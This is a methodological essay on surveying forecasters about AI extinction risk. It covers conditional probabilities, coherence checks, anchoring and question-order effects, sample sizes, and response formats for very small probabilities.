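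These results favour asking for P(U|c) directly. If the forecaster said 1.6% instead of 0.8% for an accident followed by extinction, dividing by P(c) would raise her P(U|c) from 8% to 16%.

They also bear on likelihood ratios, which are useful because a sceptic and a worried specialist can give the same one. But to work it out, the forecaster has to assume that extinction happens and estimate the probability that an accident came first. She would put that probability at 40%, and could easily confuse it with the 8% probability of extinction after an accident. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people confused probabilities in this way, though their own participants showed little sign of it.

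### Tables and correlations

It may be better to ask for joint probabilities in a table, where people can see that the cells have to add up. *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making* (Moskowitz and Sarin, 1983) found that people's conditional probabilities often broke the rules of probability, and that a joint probability table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. Consistency also depended on whether people reasoned from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely, so a format that works for one pair of events may do worse for another.

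Fewer inconsistencies don't necessarily mean better answers. A table that has to add up to 100% prevents some contradictions, but a forecaster can still put too much probability in one cell and too little in another. The accident question is especially sensitive to such errors, because rounding the smallest cell from 0.8% to 1% would raise P(U|c) to 10%.

A sensible compromise is to ask for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), fill in the table automatically, and show it to the forecaster. She would see how much of the extinction risk she estimates follows an accident and how much does not. If the split surprises her, she can change whichever answer she trusts least.

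Another option is to ask how strongly the two events are correlated. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of judging how closely variables are related. In two experiments, stating a correlation directly was the most accurate method. People also found it easier than the alternatives, and it didn't produce the mathematical inconsistencies that some other measures did.

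That last advantage disappears with rare yes-or-no events. The correlation between the accident and extinction is

[P(U and c) − P(U) × P(c)] / √[P(U) × P(¬U) × P(c) × P(¬c)]

which is 0.14 for the forecaster's numbers. Even if every extinction came after an accident, it could be no higher than 0.43, and if none did, it would be about −0.05. A forecaster who thought the link was moderately strong and said 0.5 would contradict herself without knowing it.

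Clemen and colleagues also found that averaging one person's answers from several methods can improve accuracy. A designer could therefore ask for P(U|c) and later for a multiplier. If the two answers imply different probabilities, the forecaster can reconsider them, or the researcher can average the probabilities.

### Several events at once

Asking about events one at a time doesn't show what a forecaster would think if several happened together, so McCaslin and colleagues added a sixteen-scenario survey of four events. Each person had to give a probability and an extinction risk for every scenario, or 32 numbers. The researchers made sure that the scenario probabilities added up to 100%, and the spreadsheet showed each person the overall P(U) that their answers implied.

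The panel gave a 2.8% chance of two of the events both happening, namely that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and that AI would kill over a million people without an adequate response. If both happened, the average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. If neither happened, it would roughly halve.

For a rare catastrophe, the simpler probabilities can leave a wide range of possible values for the more complex ones. Moskowitz and Sarin's argument that such grids are unnecessary therefore doesn't hold in this case, because it relies on the simpler probabilities largely determining the more complex ones. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two unrelated kinds of accident a 10% chance, so that there is a 1% chance of both. She puts the chance of extinction at 8% if the first happens and 8% if the second happens, which gives each accident a 0.8% chance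 of occurring and being followed by extinction. Her answers allow the risk of extinction after both accidents to be anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how much of each 0.8% falls in futures with both, so she would have to be asked for that risk separately.

The grid doubles in size with every added event, so five events would require 64 numbers. McCaslin and colleagues considered even four events too much work for the specialists. Splitting the future into many pieces could also inflate the total, as it did with the NASA merger. But only two of the seven superforecasters gave a higher P(U) in the grid survey than in the main one, so there is little sign that the grid generally inflates estimates.

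### The upper limit on a conditional answer

The most useful check comes from a simple fact. Extinction after an accident cannot be more likely than extinction overall:

P(c) × P(U|c) ≤ P(U)

Dividing both sides by P(c) gives the highest possible conditional probability:

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

For the accident question, the limit is 2% / 10% = 20%. The forecaster could answer 20% only if she thought extinction never happens without an accident first. The limit also keeps her likelihood ratio below about 12.

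Dividing the limit by P(U) shows that the multiplier can never exceed a ceiling of 1 / P(c). An accident with a 10% chance could multiply the risk by up to ten, and an event with a 50% chance can at most double it. Multipliers for likely and unlikely events are therefore not comparable. The table applies this ceiling to the specialists' answers in the *Conditional Trees* study. The last column gives the actual increase as a share of the largest possible one, (multiplier − 1) / (ceiling − 1).

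| Event | Average P(c) | Average multiplier | Ceiling | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 46% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 42% |
| High AI investment but weak safety by 2070 | 19% | 4.2 | 5.3 | 75% |
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 37% | 1.9 | 2.7 | 53% |
| AI systems buying goods and services on their own by 2030 | 54% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 70% |

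Disempowerment has a higher multiplier than autonomous purchasing but a lower value in the last column, which shows the share of the risk that would disappear if the event did *not* happen. For the accident question, this share is 3/9, matching the fall from 2% to 1.33%. The absence of aligned AI has a multiplier of only 1.5, but this implies that the risk would fall by about 42% if such a system did exist. Of the events the specialists rated, the absence of aligned AI had the highest value of information, at 14.7% of the maximum.

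These figures are rough because they combine averages from only four to six people per event. Averages can also appear to break the limit when every forecaster's answers are coherent. The superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment an average probability of 16%, which suggests a ceiling of about 6, yet their average multiplier was 13.4. The one superforecaster behind that high average gave the event a probability of only 0.5%, which allows a multiplier of up to 1 / 0.5% = 200. Researchers should therefore apply the check to each person's answers, not to the panel's averages.

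### Three repairs for one contradiction

Suppose another forecaster puts the probability of extinction from any AI cause at 2%, of an accident at 30%, and of extinction if there is an accident at 10%. Her last two answers imply a 30% × 10% = 3% chance of an accident followed by extinction. That is more than her 2% for all AI extinction, so at least one of the three numbers has to change.

She could raise P(U) to at least 3%, lower P(c) to at most 20%, or lower P(U|c) to at most 6.7%. But each of these minimum changes implies that extinction *cannot* happen without an accident, which she probably doesn't believe. Suppose that on reflection she thinks only 40% of extinctions would follow an accident. The repairs then have to go further:

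| Number she changes | Minimum repair | Repair if 40% of extinctions follow an accident | Multiplier after that repair | Share of the maximum value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) | 2% → 3% | 2% → 7.5% | 1.3 | 0.7% |
| P(c) | 30% → 20% | 30% → 8% | 5 | 8.2% |
| P(U\|c) | 10% → 6.7% | 10% → 2.7% | 1.3 | 0.5% |

The accident is an excellent warning sign if the forecaster's mistake was in P(c), but a nearly worthless one if her mistake was in either of the other two numbers. An analyst can't tell which number is wrong from the numbers alone. The forecaster may know that she thought about extinction for weeks but guessed the chance of an accident in five seconds, or that she imagined a terrible accident when answering one question and a minor one when answering another. She should therefore decide how to correct the numbers herself, and she may want to change more than one.

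### Prompting forecasters to revise

The survey software used by McCaslin and colleagues checked each set of answers on submission. If P(U) wasn't greater than P(U|c) × P(c), it prompted the participant, once per question, to revise the answers. The researchers then contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent at the end. Forecasters often began with incoherent numbers, so this follow-up was worthwhile.

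The rule is slightly too strict because it also rejects answers where the two sides are equal. A forecaster who thinks extinction can happen only after a particular event would get a warning for a coherent view.

A larger problem is that, for a rare catastrophe, the check catches only conditional answers that are too high. The forecaster with a P(U) of 2% and a P(c) of 30% gets a warning if she says 10%, but not if she says 0%. People who think an event matters a lot will therefore see more warnings than people who think it doesn't matter. If they respond by lowering P(U|c), the panel will look less responsive to evidence than it is.

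This could be worse if participants can't change P(U). In the *Conditional Trees* survey, superforecasters first estimated extinction risk themselves and then guessed what the specialists would say. According to a footnote, they could not revise "this forecast" later, but it's unclear whether this means only the guess or also their own estimate. If it means both, they could make only two of the three repairs, and both lower an answer about the event.

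A better prompt would show the contradiction and leave all three numbers open:

> Your answers imply a 3% chance that an accident happens and AI then causes extinction. But you put the chance of extinction from AI, with or without an accident, at 2%. Which of your three answers would you like to change?

The survey could then show the completed table, so that a forecaster who makes the smallest change needed for consistency sees that she has given extinction without an accident a probability of zero. Designers should also save the original answers so they can see which numbers forecasters change. If nearly everyone changes the same number, the prompt may be steering them.

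### Correcting or weighting answers afterwards

When participants can't revise their answers, a researcher may be tempted to correct those answers mathematically. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. Lindley, Tversky and Brown addressed it in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978), a report for the US Office of Naval Research.

One argument for correcting incoherent answers uses a penalty for inaccuracy. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The conditional answer counts only if the accident happens. For any incoherent set of answers, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty *whatever happens*. Zhao and colleagues mention this as one justification for the standard definition of conditional probability. For the incoherent forecaster, one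 such coherent set is 2.8% for extinction, 29.93% for the accident and 9.27% for extinction after an accident.

| What happens | Penalty for her answers | Penalty for the corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident and extinction | 2.2604 | 2.2590 |
| Accident, no extinction | 0.50040 | 0.50036 |
| Extinction without an accident | 1.0504 | 1.0344 |
| Neither | 0.09040 | 0.09036 |

The corrected answers do better in every row, but they aren't necessarily what she believes. The correction raises her probability of extinction by two fifths, from 2% to 2.8%, and barely changes the other two numbers, because a change that small in absolute terms adds little to a squared penalty. It also implies that the risk without an accident is only about 0.04%. She might reject both conclusions if asked. Automatic correction is a reasonable way to test whether a result depends on a few incoherent answers,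 but a researcher shouldn't report the corrected numbers as what the forecaster thinks.

Researchers can also leave the answers unchanged and give incoherent forecasters less weight in the panel's average. This helps if people who contradict themselves are less accurate. But for the accident question, weighting has the same one-sided bias as the warnings. Suppose one forecaster answers 10% and breaks the limit, while another answers 2% because she thinks the accident is irrelevant. Their simple average is 6%. Giving the first forecaster half the weight of the second lowers the average to 4.7%, even though the first forecaster's only mistake may have been in P(c).

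A separate set of questions on which people can err in either direction would measure coherence more fairly. It could include pairs of opposite events, whose probabilities should add up to 100%, and events with nested deadlines, such as an accident before 2029 and one before 2031. The researcher could also check whether the more coherent forecasters were more accurate on questions that have already resolved. Without evidence that they were, there is little reason to think that weighting forecasters by coherence improves a forecast of extinction.

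### Answers that ignore the event

A forecaster can pass every test in this section without thinking about the event. If she puts extinction at 2% and gives the same 2% when told to assume the accident happens, the joint probability is 0.2%, well below the limit. P(U|¬c) is also 2%, the multiplier and likelihood ratio are both 1, and the correlation is zero. In a grid of sixteen scenarios, she could copy the same 2% into every row, and the weighted average would exactly match her overall forecast.

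The arithmetic is the same whether she considered the accident carefully and decided that it should not change her probability, skipped the description, or remembered her first answer and saw no reason to work out another.

McCaslin and colleagues' data contain a possible example. In the quick filtering round, every superforecaster who rated the question about deep learning revenue gave answers that made its value of information zero. Two months later, in the main survey, the question ranked second among the events due by 2030. News or changes in wording could explain some differences between the rounds, and a score of zero can come from treating an event as impossible. But across the 2030 events, the correlation between people's two sets of scores was only 0.03. The zeros for deep learning revenue broke no rule of probability, so they would have passed a coherence check, as would the later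 answers.

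## Ordering the questions and limiting the pull of the unconditional figure

A forecaster who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 2%, and gives the same figure when asked to suppose that an accident has happened, may be repeating it only because she has just written it down. She may be anchoring, which means keeping an estimate close to a number already in mind. She may also want to look consistent, since a very different second answer might suggest that she hadn't thought about the first.

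### Anchoring on a number

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, recounted by Plous in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number where it stopped. They then asked for the exact percentage. Although the wheel's number was irrelevant, the median answer was 45% when it stopped at 65 and 25% when it stopped at 10.

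Professional experience doesn't prevent this. In another study that Plous describes, estate agents toured a house in Tucson and were given ten-page information packets that were identical except for the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 appraised the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 appraised it at $128,754. The average appraisals differed by nearly half as much as the listing prices, but only one agent in ten named the listing price as a main consideration.

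Plous also tested anchoring by asking more than 2,000 people, between 1985 and 1987, for the probability of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. People who first had to say whether it was above or below 1% gave lower estimates than people who saw no number, while those who first compared it with 90% or 99% gave higher ones. How much people knew or worried about nuclear war made no clear difference. An AI survey that quotes other people's forecasts in its background material could have the same effect.

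### The wish to look consistent

Anchoring works even with a random number, such as one from a spun wheel, but the wish to be consistent applies only to what people have said or done themselves. Falk and Zimmermann (2011) draw this distinction in *Preferences for Consistency* and report an experiment on the wish to be consistent. They paid 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl. Before answering, everyone learned that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615, which was useful information because the true number was 3,000. But 28 of the participants had already written down an estimate, which the experimenter had recorded.

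Those 28 people used the information less. Only 28% of them gave a final estimate within 300 of the earlier group's average, compared with 54% of the others. Their final estimates were about 500 peas further from the truth. The groups were small, and one of the two tests of how far people stayed from 2,615 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same two economists again report in *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018) that writing down a first estimate makes final beliefs less accurate, which they attribute to an internal desire to act consistently.

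The pea experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a person's own written estimate could also be an anchor. Another of their experiments is better evidence that reputation matters. Participants estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. When they could earn a bonus by being chosen by other participants, who judged them on how well their two estimates agreed, the average gap between the estimates was 17, compared with 54 without that incentive. People whose two estimates were closer together were more accurate without the incentive but not with it, so the incentive made agreement a worse guide to skill.

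A forecaster who knows that researchers will compare her answers is in a similar position. But in the letter task the right answers were equal, while P(U) and P(U|c) should often differ.

### What a halfway answer does

Suppose the forecaster would say 8% if she had no earlier number in mind, but her recorded 2% pulls her answer halfway back on the log-odds scale. The natural logarithm of the odds is −2.44 at 8% and −3.89 at 2%, so the midpoint is −3.17, or about 4%. The relative risk implied by her answers falls from 4 to 2.

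The halfway pull is an assumption, though it is close to what happened with the estate agents. A pull as strong as the wheel's would give about 4.9%. That is nearly the same as the 4.8% that the forecaster would give if she discounted a supposed accident as people in the bag experiment discounted a supposed ball. The resemblance is a problem for researchers, because the two errors follow the same formula:

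log-odds of the answer = log-odds of P(U) + α × log of the likelihood ratio

Discounting the evidence lowers α, the share of the evidence's strength that she uses. If anchoring pulls her answer halfway back to P(U), the result is the same as with an α of 0.5. An analyst therefore can't tell from an answer of 4% whether she was anchored or gave the accident too little weight.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities, most of them conditional on earlier steps having succeeded, and got a 0.4% chance that AI will do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043. One danger they name in this method is a similar error, in which forecasters drift towards unconditional probabilities when they should give conditional ones. If each of the ten answers were a tenth too low, the product would be 65% too low.

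The errors could also partly cancel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a world on course for such AI would build chip factories much faster than they would otherwise expect, but would also face a higher risk of war. If their estimates drifted towards the unconditional figures, they would put the chance of building enough factories too low and the chance of avoiding war too high. They say they avoided this error and list places where their conditional and unconditional views differ. The list shows that they adjusted their figures, but not that they adjusted them enough.

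### Whether to ask for P(U) first

If P(U) comes first, the forecaster gives it before the survey has made her think of any disaster. The researcher can then check her conditional answers against it. Writing down P(U) may also help her learn from a real event. Ebersole suggests in the dissertation *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* that committing to a prediction before seeing the evidence may reduce hindsight bias and the temptation to reinterpret that evidence. In the pea experiment, by contrast, people didn't know that more information was coming.

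Asking for P(U) last keeps it from influencing the conditional answer, but the conditional answer can then distort P(U). If a forecaster first puts the risk of extinction after an accident at 8%, this might pull her P(U) from 2% to 4%, which is halfway to 8% on a log scale. The relative risk would then be 2 instead of 4, just as it was with P(U) first, but the error would now be in the overall risk, the number newspapers are most likely to quote.

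A better option is to collect P(U) some weeks earlier and not show it again until the forecaster has given her conditional answers, though she may still remember it. Some of the specialists whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed had already spent a long time working out a figure for extinction, and gave it quickly. Someone who has published her estimate also has a reputation to protect, whatever order the survey uses. Researchers could instead ask different people for P(U) and P(U|c), but they could then compare only group averages and could not calculate each person's relative risk.

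### Ordering the other questions

P(c) should usually come before P(U|c), because imagining an event in detail can make it seem more likely. But this gives forecasters another number to anchor on, and P(c) is often much larger than the risk of extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and, without anchoring, would put the risk of extinction at 3% if it happened. Moving halfway towards 50% in log-odds would raise that answer to 15%. If P(U) is 2%, any answer above 4% is incoherent. Anchoring on P(c) may be one reason why forecasters so often start with incoherent numbers, though nobody has tested this. Asking for every P(c) before any P(U|c) would separate the two numbers, but forecasters would have to read each description twice.

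If the survey asks for both P(U|c) and P(U|¬c), the order should depend on which answer matters more. A study of warning signs should start with the accident, since it mainly asks how much the accident would change people's forecasts. But the 8% answer could then pull up the answer for no accident. A halfway pull would raise it from 1.33% to 3.3%, and the two answers would imply an overall risk of 3.8%. If the researcher wants to calculate P(U) from the two answers, it is safer to start with the likelier case, here no accident. The same pull would then lower the answer for an accident from 8% to 3.3%, but the implied overall risk would be 1.5%, closer to her 2%.

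When forecasters are asked about a series of events, each answer becomes an anchor for the next. If the question before the accident was about something far worse, and the forecaster answered 20%, a halfway pull towards that number would raise her answer for the accident from 8% to 13%. If the previous event seemed irrelevant and she answered 2%, the same pull would lower her answer for the accident to 4%. Her relative risk for the same accident could therefore be 6.4 or 2, depending on the previous question.

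Showing each person the events in random order prevents one event from always following the alarming one. It doesn't make any individual's answers more accurate, and in a small panel some events can still land in favourable positions more often by chance. For seven events, a designer can instead use seven orders in which each event appears once in every position. The survey should record the order each person saw.

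### The order in *Conditional Trees*

McCaslin and colleagues first asked superforecasters for P(U) and a guess at the specialists' figure. The superforecasters then considered the events due by 2030, followed by those due between 2050 and 2070, in random order within each part. They could review and revise their answers at the end of each part. Coding errors removed this step for some participants, so the researchers asked those participants to check their answers by hand.

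The shuffling makes it unlikely that position explains a large difference between two events in the same part. But with seven events and eight people, each event came first only about once on average. Shuffling also can't separate the effect of an event's date from the effect of its position, because everyone saw the later events last, when they might have been more practised, more tired or more influenced by their earlier answers.

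Everyone gave P(U) first, so the design can't show how much it influenced later answers either. The superforecasters also had in mind their guess at the specialists' forecast. The specialists' actual average was 16.8%, so a fairly accurate guess would have been a second anchor, much higher than the superforecasters' own forecasts. It could have raised their later answers while their own forecasts lowered them. The specialists weren't asked for such a guess, which is another reason to be careful when comparing how strongly the two groups reacted.

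The review let people correct an answer that looked wrong beside the others, but it may also have encouraged them to make their answers more similar. Saving each answer before and after the review would show how often people moved P(U|c) closer to P(U).

### Experiments on question order

In *Order Matters*, Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch ran a split-ballot test of question order with finance chiefs of companies in Switzerland between late 2014 and 2017. One question asked for a single forecast of inflation in two years' time. Another asked for the probability that inflation would fall within each of eight ranges. A computer chose at random which came first.

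| | Single forecast first (637 answers) | Ranges first (631 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average single forecast | 0.76% | 0.92% |
| Average implied by the ranges | 0.68% | 0.66% |
| Single forecast inconsistent with the ranges | 18% | 25% |

The order changed the average single forecast by 0.16 percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, but hardly affected the answers about ranges. Exchange-rate forecasts in the same survey didn't differ between the groups, which is what we would expect if the order of the inflation questions was responsible. Each question seemed to produce more accurate forecasts when it came first, though only one of the four comparisons behind this was statistically significant at the 5% level.

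People who started with the ranges gave answers that implied inflation of 0.66% on average. Anchoring on that figure should have lowered their single forecasts, but their forecasts were higher, so anchoring doesn't explain the result. An earlier question can push the next answer away from the previous number, and a designer shouldn't assume that every order effect is anchoring.

Earlier questions can also affect opinions that involve no numbers. Falk and Zimmermann asked 95 students whether a murderer should stay in prison for life. Of those who saw only this question, 92% agreed, compared with 68% of those who were first given the option of endorsing a second chance for everyone, including dangerous criminals.

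Neither experiment asked about a catastrophe. The nuclear war surveys did, but Plous varied a number in the question rather than the order of the questions. None of these results shows how large an order effect to expect when P(U) is 2% and the respondents are experienced forecasters.

### Separating anchoring from discounting

In the experiment proposed earlier, some forecasters learn an unpublished result about an AI model, others suppose it, and the rest hear nothing about it. This experiment could separate anchoring from discounting if half of each of the first two groups stated P(U) before judging the event. There would then be five groups, including the forecasters who hear nothing and give only P(U).

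The table shows what each explanation predicts for an event that should raise the risk from 2% to 8%. It assumes that the earlier number pulls answers halfway toward it, that α is 0.63 for evidence people are asked to suppose and, for simplicity, that people make full use of evidence they learn is real.

| Explanation | P(U) first, event supposed | P(U) first, event learned | No P(U) first, event supposed | No P(U) first, event learned |
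|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither error | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Pull from the first number | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Discounting of supposed evidence | 4.8% | 8% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Both | 3.1% | 4% | 4.8% | 8% |
| Pull only when the event is supposed | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If stating P(U) first lowers the answers of both supposers and learners, designers should collect it in a separate session. If supposers give lower answers in either order, changing the order won't help, and the survey has to help people reason about the event. The 2012 election experiment gives some reason to expect the second pattern, because supposers answered much like people with no evidence even though nobody had asked them for an unconditional probability.

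In the last row, stating P(U) first holds down participants' answers when the news is imagined but not when it is real. A researcher who compared only the two groups that stated P(U) first would see 4% and 8% and wrongly conclude that people always discount supposed evidence. If all four groups answered about 2%, like the fifth group, participants probably found the event uninformative, and the experiment would need a stronger event.

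People who don't have to state P(U) may still think of a figure, so the experiment could underestimate the pull. It also can't separate anchoring from the wish to be consistent. Showing another group a stranger's estimate of 2%, instead of asking for their own, would help distinguish the two. If the stranger's number held answers down as much as people's own numbers do, anchoring would be the better explanation. If only people's own numbers had this effect, the wish to be consistent would explain it better.

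### An event that should not matter

Some forecasters may change their estimate because being asked the question suggests that they should. A designer can check for this by including an irrelevant event, such as the 2030 men's football World Cup final going to penalties, for which the relative risk should be 1. If the panel's average estimate of extinction risk is 2% unconditionally, 2.5% given a penalty shoot-out and 4% given an AI accident, the doubling from 2% to 4% overstates the accident's effect. The 4% is only 1.6 times the estimate for the irrelevant event.

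The researcher should also look at individual answers, because some people may raise their probabilities while others lower them, leaving the average unchanged. Forecasters might recognize an obviously silly question as a trap. A question about an AI company changing its logo would be less conspicuous, though some forecasters might find a reason to think the change matters.

The football control question can't detect anchoring, because its correct answer is the forecaster's unconditional figure. A forecaster who copies an unconditional 2% into every box will get it right, even though 2% is the wrong answer to the accident question.

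### How many people the test needs

The required number of participants depends on d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a medium effect of d = 0.5, this gives 63 people per group, or 64 with a small correction. The five groups, including the one that doesn't hear about the event, would therefore need 320 people in total. Testing whether the pull is stronger for supposers than for learners would take about 126 people in each of the other four groups, if the two pulls differ by half a standard deviation.

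Groups of eight can reliably detect only effects of about d = 1.5 or larger. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 1.45 on the log-odds scale, so that the gap between 4% and 8% is a medium effect. Even if P(U) pulled every answer from 8% back to 2%, d would be only 1, and groups of eight would miss the effect about half the time. The superforecaster panel in *Conditional Trees* had eight members, so dividing it between two question orders would have left four in each.

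Mixing sceptics and worried specialists would make the pull harder to detect. If half a panel answered about 0.25% and the other half about 16.8%, that difference alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.2, and detecting the same halfway pull would take about 145 people per group. Researchers should therefore randomise within each camp and compare people only with others from the same camp. They could also ask everyone about a different catastrophe some weeks earlier and adjust for those answers. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the number of people needed per group would fall from 64 to about 23, without anyone having to write down P(U) first.

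Detecting an effect as small as the one in the Swiss survey would take about 250 people per group, far more than any of the AI risk panels had. Research teams could get closer to that number by pooling their results. If each team used the same wording and randomly assigned half its panel to give P(U) first and the other half to give it last, eight surveys of 16 people would provide 64 people for each order.

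## Recording small probabilities and testing whether answers respond to size

Many of the superforecasters in the AI studies give initial probabilities so low that the answer form limits what they can express. A forecaster at 0.1% who thinks an accident would double the risk needs to write 0.2%. If the form accepts only whole percentages, she must choose between 0% and 1%, so the risk will appear to have fallen to zero or risen tenfold from the 0.1% she gave elsewhere. If both answers must be whole percentages, she will probably give the same number twice, and the researcher will record no change.

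Allowing decimals only partly solves the problem. With one decimal place, 0.1% stands for anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, and 0.2% for anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, so a recorded doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% could be a relative risk anywhere from 1 to 5. Zeros are worse, because relative risk is undefined when the starting probability is zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a few per cent of the answers about extinction were exactly zero, and most of those came from superforecasters.

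### Ways of writing a small number

| Format | 0.1% becomes | 0.2% becomes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 0% or 1% | 0% or 1% | Hides the change |
| Percentages with decimals | 0.1% | 0.2% | Easy to misplace a zero |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | The number falls as the risk rises |
| Log scale | 3.0 | 2.7 | Unfamiliar, and also runs backwards |
| List of known risks | Rarer than having a birthday tomorrow | The same | Wide gaps between the items |

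The log scale in the table comes from *The Improbability Scale*, which proposes converting a probability p to −log₁₀(p). A certain event scores 0, being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. Each one-point increase means an event is ten times less likely. Doubling a probability always lowers the score by about 0.3, whether from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 2% to 4%, so the scale works well for relative risk if the form records at least one decimal place.

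An ordinary line from 0 to 1 is poorly suited to recording small probabilities. On a 10-centimetre line, 0.1% and 0.2% are a tenth of a millimetre apart. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists marking conditional probabilities about oesophageal cancer on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They felt the line gave them little guidance, and when several answers shared a line, they seemed to space their marks to look attractive. Asking them to picture 100 patients didn't work well either, because the cancer is rare.

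Researchers who collect answers as "1 in X" should convert them to probabilities before averaging, because averaging the values of X can greatly understate the mean probability. If one forecaster answers 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, averaging the values of X gives 1 in 5,050, or about 0.02%. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.505%, about 25 times as high.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Institute learned how much the format can matter when it surveyed the public alongside its tournament. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the experiment in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The researchers recruited 912 college graduates online and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI. The median answers were 5% for any cause and 2% for AI, between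 those of the tournament's superforecasters and its specialists.

The researchers then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. It began with ten examples of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning during one's lifetime and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Participants then estimated the risk of extinction by filling in X in "1 in X".

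| Median for extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

No argument about AI came between the two sets of answers. A plausible explanation is that many people had only a verbal judgment, such as "very unlikely", and chose a number that sounded right on the form in front of them. Karger recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the risk of extinction at about 15%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* similarly observed that 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high.

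The experiment doesn't show which change caused the fall, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. People were also answering for a second time, and some may have taken the new form as a hint that their first answers were too high. Another reader suggested separating the causes by giving rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and common ones as "1 in X" (1 in 6 for rolling a five). Adding the two missing combinations, percentages with common examples and "1 in X" with rare ones, would complete a four-group experiment.

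Some evidence suggests that the examples affected people's answers. When the researchers removed the lowest ones in a later survey, several people chose the lowest value still on the list. Such a person's answer would be about 33 times as high if the list ended at 1 in 300,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. In a conditional survey, choosing the lowest value for both P(U) and P(U|c) would imply a relative risk of 1, whatever the event.

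When the response format can change an answer this much, researchers can learn almost nothing from the gap between two small numbers given in different formats. A panel at 0.1% in one format may well agree with a panel at 0.2% in another. Comparisons within one format could be more reliable. The public put total extinction risk at 2.5 times the AI risk when answering in percentages and at twice the AI risk when answering in "1 in X", so the ratio changed little while both numbers fell sharply. This is only one ratio between two medians, and it doesn't involve a conditional probability, but it suggests that P(U|c) divided by P(U) might stay about the same under a change of format that makes either number useless by itself.

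The value-of-information score would be affected more. The accident question scores 6.6% of the maximum for a forecaster who starts at 2% and quadruples her estimate, but about 1.7% for one who starts at 1 in 30 million and also quadruples it. One person's ranking of events would hardly change, but it would be a mistake to compare scores between people who used different forms.

### Whether experienced forecasters would do the same

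Karger said in 2024 that the Institute had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists. An Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, expected a smaller effect among them, since many specialists already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. The reader who had raised the problem replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the form lowered superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 0.38% probability of AI extinction would become about 1 in 260,000.

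Forecasters' record on other questions is only limited evidence that their very small probabilities are accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 tournament questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But such questions test whether people can tell 20% from 60%, not whether they can tell 0.1% from 0.001%.

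The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why an ordinary track record can't show whether a forecaster overstates small probabilities. In its example, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The essay estimates that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better under a rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability.

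Much of that number comes from luck in which events each forecaster gets. If both forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and if all those events had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is still far more than 38. Asking about risks whose frequency is already known is better, because the researcher can compare each answer with the right one without waiting for events to happen. Karger tried this on Rodriguez during the interview. She first put the risk of dying from a bee or wasp sting below 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after he told her the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

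The lightning figure raised Rodriguez's answer about stings and probably helped lower the public's answers about AI. Both sets of answers moved towards the example, which made the one about stings more accurate, but nobody knows whether it did the same for those about AI. Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on whether some formats give more accurate answers about small probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people were encouraging, but Karger said the researchers did not yet know what worked.

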